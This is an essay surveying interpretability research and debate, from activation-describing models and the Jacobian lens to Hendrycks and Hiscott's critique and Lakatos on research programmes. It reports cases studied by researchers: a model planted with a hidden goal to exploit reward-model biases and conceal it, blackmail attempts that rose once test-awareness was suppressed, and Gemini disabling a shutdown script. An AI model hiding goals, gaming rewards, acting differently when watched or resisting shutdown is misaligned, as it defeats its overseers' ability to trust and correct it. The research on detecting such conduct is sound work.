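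The source of such an answer is harder to identify. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that. If the conversation mentions leaves and bark, any reader could guess "tree", so a correct answer needn't reveal anything beyond what the text already suggests.

Oracles can also make things up. Researchers at Anthropic trained some of their own, and one of them, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Scores also moved by about 10% in either direction when the researchers reworded a question. They used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may make things up less often.

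### Turning activations into words and back

The same researchers wanted descriptions that don't depend on anyone asking the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. A *verbaliser* describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens, and a *reconstructor* is trained to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. Training lowers the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, but a passage of English replaces the sparse list of latents. The method doesn't require that features be directions or that only a few be active at once.

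A description can achieve a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. Training on these summaries gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

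SAEs can reach such scores with the wrong features, so the score alone means little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activation should encode. The descriptions improved on all five tests during training, though on one test the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model that only read the input would probably do well on all five.

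The descriptions were more impressive as a source of leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions long before it appeared in the model's output, as though the model were treating the user as a native speaker of it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

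They also edited descriptions to steer the model. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation. But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

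### When the description is invented

A verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Such false claims were common and did not become rarer as the reconstructions improved.

The training objective may help explain this. The reconstructor can still infer from the wrong chronicle that the text is about Korean history, so a false detail can bring the reconstruction closer to the original. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting a true one harmed the reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false claim on a related subject harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one.

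The researchers recommend trusting themes more than details, and trusting claims that recur over several tokens. Both rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. But auditors most want to rely on claims such as whether the model "believes" it is being tested, which can't be checked in the same way. The summaries used at the start make this problem worse, because the verbaliser learned from them what another AI imagines a model to be thinking. The researchers concede that their prompt "leads the witness" and that the resulting biases are unknown.

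They looked for indirect evidence by changing how likely the model was to suspect a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if the description for any of those tokens did. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

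The rate also fell or stayed level when the researchers made prompts more realistic, though that alone could mean the verbaliser was reacting to text that looked like an exam. With the prompts unchanged, the rate rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away, so the descriptions seem to track something in the model. The percentages don't measure how strong any such awareness is.

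Descriptions of a model's activations can also miss its awareness that it is being tested. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model stated it outright. Sampling only 50 tokens explains part of the gap, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the explicit statement showed no sign of awareness. So when a description doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

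### An audit with and without each tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared AI auditors with different tools. The auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal. The model had learned from invented research documents that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited the biases.

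Auditors with descriptions of the activations could win without seeing any training data, which the researchers say earlier tools hadn't reliably achieved. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the audit. The SAEs had a latent for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the idea that connected the habits. When auditors could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

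The comparison is flawed as evidence about interpretability because the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the invented documents, while the SAE was a new network trained on general text. When the verbaliser received an activation from a recipe containing chocolate, it might have supplied the connection to reward models from its own training. An auditor may not mind, since the audit uncovers the secret either way. But the result would then show that researchers can train a copy of a model to reveal what the model has learned, not that they can read it in the activation.

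Models trained to describe activations would let pragmatic interpretability continue without SAEs. They are also some evidence that researchers can learn useful facts from activations without assuming that features are sparse directions. They contribute little to ambitious interpretability, because they don't explain the algorithm that the model follows. Without SAEs, their users would also lose a way to check the descriptions. When Opus 4.6 correctly answered a sum with 491, ignoring a rigged calculator that returned 492, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the influence of SAE features.

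### Reading out the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method that needs neither a describer nor a learned dictionary. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in an activation h at one layer would change the model's final-layer activations, for the current token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer:

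J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them.

The researchers built the lens without dictionary learning and used SAE features mainly as a cross-check. But the method keeps some of the assumptions behind SAEs. Each token has a single direction, and to list the concepts in an activation, the researchers look for a sparse sum of these directions, usually no more than 25 of them. The directions still form a dictionary, but the researchers calculate it from the model, and its labels are the model's own vocabulary.

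When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 such questions.

The lens directions account for only a small part of the activations. In a version of this experiment with 90 questions, the researchers represented the unspoken concept by a difference in average activations and split it in two. The part that the lens directions could express typically made up 10–15% of its variance, but exchanging that part changed the answer on 61% of questions, compared with 28% for exchanging the rest. If this result holds, SAE training tends to miss some of what matters most for reasoning because it favours high-variance directions. Natural language autoencoders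 minimise the same kind of error as SAEs and may have the same fault.

The lens has also been used to study alignment. In the blackmail test, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for a set of such words, the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 to 13. The model had therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though it still refused in most cases after the change.

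These results are a serious problem for anyone who concludes from the failure of SAEs that activations don't contain meaningful directions. They help much less with listing everything a model represents, because the lens has trouble with concepts that have no single-token name and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some routine computations also don't use the directions it reads. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the wrong language if asked but kept writing fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become just as automatic, and the lens might then show no sign of it.

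## The argument from a record of failed methods

Parameter decomposition and verbal descriptions of activations have had early successes, but so did SAEs. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has repeatedly raised and disappointed hopes for over a decade because it starts from a mistaken idea of what a neural network is, and treats that record as evidence of the mistake.

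### The premises

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks are complex systems. Their behaviour emerges from countless weak interactions, and people can't easily reduce it to simple mechanisms.
2. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp leaves out the edge cases, which is often where the risks are.
3. Interpretability methods have repeatedly caused excitement and then disappointed.
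4. So mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources, and safety plans should assume that it won't work. (Hendrycks and Hiscott don't ask for all such research to stop.)

The claim about disappointment is about the people who study networks, unlike the claims about complexity and edge cases, which are about the networks themselves. Methods can fail repeatedly on a system that has a clear mechanism. A commenter on Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* points to a 2017 article by Jonas and Kording, who tried neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor. Engineers know exactly how a microprocessor works, but the methods didn't reveal it. Establishing that networks are irreducible therefore takes evidence beyond a run of failures.

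### Complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. They say it is only an assumption that an AI's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

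The Stanford linguist Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't discouraged. Networks are indeed easier to access. The interpretability researcher David Bau told Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that neuroscientists can take five years to look at a handful of neurons, whereas he can look at billions of neural signals in minutes. But he added that the challenge is then to make sense of them all. People also designed only the architecture and the training procedure, and training set the weights, which nobody understands.

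Another commenter on Sharkey's post argues that researchers have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on for several years, so their limited progress is weak evidence that they have the wrong framework. Such evidence would be a reason to look for a better framework, though, and Potts himself accepts that current approaches may not succeed.

The comparison with the weather helps Hendrycks and Hiscott less than they suggest. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they calculate how pressure, temperature and moisture in one place affect conditions nearby, and those are mechanisms at a higher level. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* likens neural networks to steam engines, which people used before they understood them. Thermodynamics eventually explained steam engines in terms of heat and pressure, without following individual molecules. Both examples favour finding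 the right level of description. Interpretability researchers had already moved up a level when they turned from single neurons to directions across a whole activation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also have some direct evidence. Removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour very little, and they conclude that single components reveal less than the organisation of the whole. But redundancy could also explain this. An airliner can stay in the air after losing one of its two engines, even though it needs engines to fly. Redundancy does spoil the standard experiment of removing a part to see what it did, and Google DeepMind count this "self-repair" among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering a network.

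Smith, who is listed first on DeepMind's post on SAEs, raises a harder problem. He argues that anyone who wants to use interpretability against strategic deception probably has to work out first how descriptions of intentions relate to descriptions of algorithms. Someone might trace every step of a computation and still not know which steps, if any, amount to deceiving. The same difficulty arises at a higher level of description, since a researcher who finds a direction that seems to represent honesty still has to show that it tracks honesty and not, say, obedience.

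### Edge cases

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

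This argument is convincing for any account that a person is supposed to hold in mind all at once. But people can consult an account as they would an encyclopaedia, without holding all of it in mind. Much of a language model presumably stores facts about the world that don't need explaining one by one. A researcher who wants to know why a model did one particular thing may need to understand only a small part of it.

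It is hard to be sure that the rest of the model doesn't matter. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that a perfect answer to even one question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Bushnaq and colleagues met this problem on a small scale when their six-part explanation of one pronoun failed under a search for damaging combinations of the remaining parts. So the premise is strong against any plan that needs a guarantee, such as enumerative safety, and weaker against investigations of particular behaviours.

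Google DeepMind have a fairly similar view of networks. They think some legible structure shows the main factors behind a model's behaviour, but a long tail of messy heuristics also matters for performance. They attribute interpretability's successes to the legible part, and are willing to ignore the heuristics or try to limit their effects.

Whether a summary of a model can safely leave out rare cases depends on the danger. If a self-driving car misreads an unusual road sign, the fault could easily lie in what the summary leaves out. A hidden aim that shapes a model's choices throughout a long task might have to be more prominent, though nobody has shown that it would be. The edge-case objection also applies to the methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A single direction for honesty is a far shorter summary of a model than a dictionary with millions of latents, so it presumably leaves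 out more.

### A claim that most neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. If he is right, networks are much less tangled than either Hendrycks and Hiscott or most SAE researchers supposed. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one side of a neuron's range, since positive and negative values can mean different things.)

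Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, Cammarata and other researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

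On this view, researchers were mostly wrong to think that networks have superposition, the problem SAEs were built to solve. The failure of SAEs would then be good news for interpretability, because the parts researchers were looking for would be the neurons they already had.

But the audit is preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK, and thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. Leo Gao, who wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, reportedly called it "fine".

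Loose explanations are a serious worry here, because an inventive enough person can find something in common between almost any two things. The V-shape explanation is persuasive because it fits images beyond the cats and cars that prompted it. Cammarata also describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Trusting that description would require evidence that it predicts the neuron's activity on new text.

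### Five disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a case where such a pattern did not hold up. In 2021, researchers found a compelling theme in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the theme disappeared when they switched to another dataset.

The other items on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list are feature visualisation, saliency maps, DeepMind's study of its Chinchilla model and SAEs. Feature visualisation, from 2015, produces images that strongly activate a neuron, but they are often too strange to interpret unless someone picks the best ones. In the Chinchilla study, researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

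Even if we accept all five as failures, they support only a limited conclusion. Suppose we had no idea beforehand how often interpretability methods succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the next method's chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After five failures that is 1 in 7, or about 14%, and by the same reasoning there is about a 45% chance that at least one of the next five methods succeeds. It would be reckless for a safety plan to rely on the next method, but that method could still be worth funding, depending on how valuable success would be.

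The calculation also assumes that the list is a fair sample, but Potts lists successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising a network's features to design a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for another type of language model. Potts also credits interpretability with the work that gave models longer context windows, though there he counts any careful study of how networks represent things as interpretability. If the term is that broad, it is hard to see how anyone could build a model without interpretability, and the examples are little evidence about the more specialised research that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to cut.

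Potts is wary of dismissing any field too early, because he has seen such dismissals prove wrong. His examples are neural networks, which many people considered a dead end, and reinforcement learning, which was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Both fields recovered, but a list of dismissed fields that never did would be longer and less memorable, so his examples are as selective as the failures on the other list. His advice to judge a field claim by claim is sounder.

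Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Nobody is publicly known to have predicted the problem or helped fix it by analysing the model's internals. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

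Interpretability now has better candidates for success. In a real audit, a steering vector reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and revealed misaligned behaviour, and Google uses probes to monitor Gemini. Neither required explaining much about the model, so these successes depended more on access to its internals than on understanding them.

### Waves of research

Sharkey interprets the same history more hopefully, using ideas from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to Kuhn, scientists work within a shared framework, or *paradigm*, until so many unsolved anomalies accumulate that the field enters a crisis and adopts a new paradigm. Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability has gone through smaller versions of this cycle, which he calls waves.

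In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied individual neurons, and just showing that networks contained interesting structure was an achievement. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended it. In the second wave, from 2022, researchers explained these neurons by superposition and tried to undo the superposition with sparse dictionary learning, but new anomalies appeared. Nobody could satisfactorily define a feature, say where a multidimensional feature begins and ends, or explain why features are arranged geometrically as they are. Researchers also ran into feature splitting and absorption, and had no agreed way to treat a representation spread over several layers. Sharkey thinks DeepMind's SAE results of March 2025 finally tipped the second wave into crisis, and he tentatively suggests parameter decomposition as part of a third.

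If he is right, the failures Hendrycks and Hiscott list aren't independent. Feature visualisation and the BERT neuron belong to the first wave, and both were undermined by the mistaken assumption that each neuron means one thing. Counting waves instead of methods leaves two failures, and Laplace's rule then gives the next attempt a 1 in 4 chance of success.

Sharkey works on parameter decomposition himself and acknowledges that much of his account is subjective. Cammarata's claim would also undermine that account, because if superposition was a misdiagnosis, the second wave was a detour and not an advance on the first. No single successor has taken over since. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's account from September 2026, describes a field that has given up hope of "One True Technique" and is starting to feel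 exciting again.

### Lessons from older research

One commenter on Sharkey's post gave a less flattering explanation for the pattern. The commenter suggested that researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distance themselves from earlier methods of explaining AI that had turned out to have fundamental weaknesses, and that they then ignored the literature on those methods and saw their own fail in exactly the same ways. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs failed, and thought the time it took anyone to draw attention to the failure should have started a discussion about how the community does science.

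At least two cases fit. In the first, a 2020 paper found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. Five years later, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random language models got similar label scores to those trained on real ones. In the second, the work on the BERT neuron showed in 2021 that a pattern in the most activating examples may not extend to other text, yet researchers went on to label millions of latents mainly from such examples.

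Neuroscientists had known about sparse coding since 1996 and about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998. Sharkey also thinks that knowing this work better would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

If the commenter is right, the record reflects badly on researchers' habits and is weaker evidence about whether networks can be understood. Comparing results with a random network takes little work, and so does checking a label on a second dataset. But the next method then deserves no more initial trust than SAEs did until it passes the tests that the older methods failed.

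### Which research the argument reaches

The two published versions of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article open with different accounts of a decision at Google DeepMind. The newsletter says that DeepMind gave a lower priority to "mechanistic interpretability". The version on the website of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the article, says that the team gave a lower priority to SAEs, "their leading approach" to mechanistic interpretability. The website version is correct, and the newsletter's wording makes a decision about one method look like a judgment on the whole research programme.

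Their argument doesn't reach every way of looking inside a model either, because they recommend one. *Representation engineering*, the area that Zou, Phan and colleagues identified in a paper Hendrycks co-wrote, studies patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits, and uses them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. People who study internals therefore have at least three different aims:

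| Aim | What researchers want | How they judge progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | A complete or nearly complete account of how a network works | Whether explanations survive increasingly strict tests |
| Pragmatic | Enough understanding to solve a particular problem | Results on tasks, compared with simpler methods |
| Top-down | Patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Whether the patterns help people monitor and control a model |

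The top-down approach has a better record than SAEs in some respects. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest and harder to attack, and the vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 was a simple example of the same approach. But they fault SAEs for losing to a simple baseline, and steering vectors have the same problem, since prompting easily beat them in AxBench.

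The approaches also overlap. A commenter on Hendrycks and Hiscott's article reported that most single SAE latents in one small model had almost no causal effect, but some groups of latents that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single latent. If that holds up, SAEs can lead researchers to the kind of pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour.

### DeepMind's change of aim

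Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from the ambitious aim to the pragmatic one, partly out of disappointment. Besides self-repair, the team mentions the persistent errors of dictionary learning, superposition across layers, and the cost of training models to be readable. Current systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, which makes their algorithms far more complicated than those behind a single prediction.

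The other main reason was that newer models behave in ways earlier ones didn't, such as recognising tests, so researchers can now study safety problems that used to be hypothetical. The team picks a task that stands in for a larger goal, such as extracting a hidden aim planted in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving SAEs' reconstruction scores, and much more once it began asking what SAEs could do.

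The decision depended partly on timing. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. It can't rule out that the ambitious aim would succeed with more time, and calls that aim "one bet among several". Three weeks after the announcement, the team released a new collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, so it hasn't abandoned SAEs.

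Nanda had already moved in this direction by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him and summarised his view: the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". But Nanda didn't draw Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion. He said he didn't want massive cuts to investment in the field, and that although interpretability probably couldn't guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, he didn't expect anything else to do so.

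The record supports the pragmatic aim better than the others, partly because that aim is less demanding. Researchers can also count successes toward it that don't involve a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority over allowing the shutdown. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. This was good safety research, but the method was black-box in the sense used earlier.

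In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh sees a danger in judging methods this way. Interpretability research has to compete with black-box methods on the same tasks, despite overhead that they avoid. The work that survives will be whatever performs best, which may not be what produces understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

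### Gao's defence of the ambitious aim

Gao, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, replied within days that the ambitious aim was still viable. He pointed to the simpler circuits his team had found in sparse models, and gave two reasons to want full understanding. One was that it can help determine whether a model is scheming, or settle other questions where competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour. He compared this to using a debugger to watch a program run, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. The other was that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of AI is about to break it.

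He also thinks that researchers can measure their progress. One test replaces a model's activations with what an explanation predicts they should be and checks whether the model still works. He says that every existing method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually make them harder. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it also means that all the progress so far has been on weaker tests, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could cite the same zero scores in support of their argument.

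The commenter who thinks perfect answers are unattainable suspects that ambitious researchers will fall back on explanations that are merely more robust than those from other methods, and asks why that work shouldn't then be called pragmatic. Another commenter replies that it would still differ from pragmatic work. If developers train a model against a detector, the model may learn to hide whatever the detector picks up. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and it might show developers what went wrong.

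The evidence so far does not settle whether such understanding is possible for a large model, and Gao concedes that it may not be. His next milestone is an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Even if his team builds one, developers will need some other way to check the models they are releasing now.

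## Whether a portfolio of methods can be refuted

Researchers who have lost confidence in SAEs can turn to linear probes, parameter decomposition, readable models or verbal descriptions of activations. If all of those fail, someone will propose another method. A critic could fairly ask whether any result would count against interpretability, since its supporters need only claim that some method will work.

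### A claim that no failure contradicts

The full claim is that there is a method for looking inside an AI system and finding out whether it is aligned. It sets no limit on who finds the method, when, or with what resources. Logicians call this an unrestricted existential claim, like Popper's example "there are white ravens". Finding one white raven would prove Popper's example, but someone who had seen a million black ravens still wouldn't have disproved it, because there might be a white one where nobody has looked. Likewise, one successful method would prove the claim about interpretability, but no finite number of failures can disprove it.

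Popper wanted scientific claims to be refutable, so he excluded claims like "some method will eventually work" from science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one of his objections to a rival standard, verifiability, was that it counts "unicorns exist" as scientific. The opposite claim, that no method will ever work, does better by his standard because a single success would refute it, but being refutable doesn't make it more likely to be true.

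He allowed that an existential claim can become testable when a theory specifies what to look for. Chemists failed to find element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. The claim that some method will work could similarly become testable if its supporters said what the method would have to achieve and by when.

### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, explained why scientists can reasonably keep working on a theory after its predictions fail. He thought Popper's rules would make them abandon good theories too early. In his account, a research programme has a *hard core* of claims that its researchers have decided not to give up, surrounded by a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, they change the auxiliary assumptions and keep the core.

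He illustrated this in his lectures with an invented story that goes further than the search for Vulcan. Astronomers can't find the unseen planet that would explain an irregular orbit, so they propose that a cloud of dust is hiding it and send a satellite to detect the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, they question its instruments and still don't question Newton's theory.

Lakatos thought this could be excellent science. He called a programme *progressive* if each change to the belt leads to new predictions and at least some come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain failures after the event, or the new predictions keep failing. His example of degeneration was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened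 in Russia, they explained the failed prediction afterwards.

The hard core of interpretability might be the claims that people can understand the internal causes of a network's behaviour and that this understanding is enough to show whether the network is aligned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a version of the first claim the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make clear to a person.

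Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they say that a disproof should make researchers consider changing direction. But the principle would be hard to disprove as it stands, because nobody has yet defined the class of intelligences it covers. If a model resisted every attempt at explanation, a defender could say that the model fell outside the class. The weak form also leaves "most" undefined, and the exceptions could include the rare behaviour that a safety check is supposed to catch.

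The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why a hard core is difficult to falsify. Researchers are reluctant to give it up, and, as Duhem pointed out, it often predicts nothing by itself.

The predictions come from the belt, which includes assumptions such as these:

- features are directions, and few of them are active at once
- a dictionary that reconstructs activations well contains the model's features
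- one layer at a time is enough to look at
- the chosen tasks are ones where understanding should help

Some of these assumptions are easy to miss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who trains an SAE may think their findings come from the data alone, when they have already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Choosing a TopK or JumpReLU design adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

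The line between core and belt also depends on whose programme it is. Linearity and sparsity were the core for someone who set out to make sparse dictionary learning work, but they are part of the belt for someone who wants to check AI systems by any internal means. Two researchers can therefore agree that SAEs have failed but disagree about whether any part of the core has failed. Since researchers choose the core, they should specify it before the results come in.

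By Lakatos's standard, the record so far is mixed. SAE researchers predicted that sparse probes would generalise better than ordinary ones, but the sparse probes did worse. Peng and colleagues then argued that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts. This argument was testable, because it suggests that SAEs should help auditors find a hidden goal, but they didn't reliably help in Anthropic's audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other methods have done better. OpenAI's researchers predicted from a circuit in a sparse model that the model would misjudge long nested lists, and it did. That supports the claim that people can understand some small networks, but it is only weak evidence that they could show that a large one is aligned.

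Lakatos said that researchers should abandon a programme when it degenerates in the long run and there is a better rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he always required a rival, since he seemed to think people could reasonably abandon Marxism without one. He set no deadline, and he thought a degenerating programme could recover, so his account is more useful for explaining why people may persist than for deciding when they should stop.

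Individual researchers can leave a programme before anyone settles whether it has been refuted, though. Lakatos noted that setbacks lead most scientists to shelve a programme and join others where success is easier, and he didn't regard this as refuting the programme they left. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did much the same when it gave up the ambitious aim without claiming it was impossible.

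### What repeated failures should do to confidence

Failures can make a claim less likely without disproving it. How much less likely depends on how the methods are related, as a numerical example illustrates.

Suppose that interpretability has a 60% chance of being viable, as in the earlier calculation for a single result. This time, treat each failure as conclusive, so that a method that fails its test really doesn't work. Let q be the probability that all the methods tried so far would fail even if the programme were viable. After they have all failed, the probability that it is viable is

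0.6q / (0.6q + 0.4)

If each method has a 0.3 chance of working in a viable programme, and the methods are independent, then the probability q that five methods all fail in such a programme is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Five failures therefore lower the probability of viability to 20%. If the five methods either all work or all fail, q is still 0.7, and the probability of viability only falls to 51%.

Real methods are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that all five rely on one assumption, which has a 0.6 chance of being true if the programme is viable, and that each method then works with probability 0.5. Each method still has a 0.3 chance of working overall if the programme is viable, but five failures now leave a 39% chance that it is viable. The failures count much more against the shared assumption, whose probability, if the programme is viable, falls from 60% to about 4%.

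Researchers may also try their best ideas first. If the methods are independent but each has half the prior chance of success of the one before (0.3, then 0.15, then 0.075, and so on), even endless failures never lower confidence in the programme below about 43%.

| Methods that have failed | Independent | One shared assumption | Stand or fall together | Each half as promising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
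| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 42% | 45% | 51% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 39% | 51% | 44% |
| 10 | 4% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

The right-hand column illustrates the critics' worry well. Someone could keep adding less and less promising methods, see them all fail, and remain almost as confident as they were after the second failure.

But this confidence would be of little practical use. At the start, the chance that at least one method in the endless series works is about 29%. After five failures, the chance that any later method works is less than 1%, even though the programme still has a 44% chance of being viable. Nearly all of that 44% consists of cases where looking inside a model could work but nobody ever finds out how. A funder should care about the chance that one of the next few methods will work, and this falls sharply in the halving case.

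The halving is a pessimistic assumption because it ignores what researchers could learn from earlier methods. Gao expects that an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. If so, later methods could have a better chance than earlier ones, and their failure would be stronger evidence against interpretability as a whole.

### Which failures are independent

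Nineteenth-century chemists had a long series of failures that turned out to have one cause. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights didn't fit (chlorine's is about 35.5), and he blamed impurities, so chemists tried one purification method after another. The weights still didn't fit, and in 1860 Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation.

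As Lakatos explains, all of these attempts relied on the assumption that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. That assumption was false, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two forms, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave alike in chemical reactions, so separating them takes physical methods. Rutherford's school worked this out after 1910. Decades of failed purification were strong evidence that chemistry could not separate the substances, but much weaker evidence against Prout's hypothesis.

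Lakatos concludes that there was never a reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but this is easier to see in hindsight. Stas couldn't have known that the failures had a shared cause, and a chemist who moved on to something else in 1860 wouldn't have missed much for 50 years.

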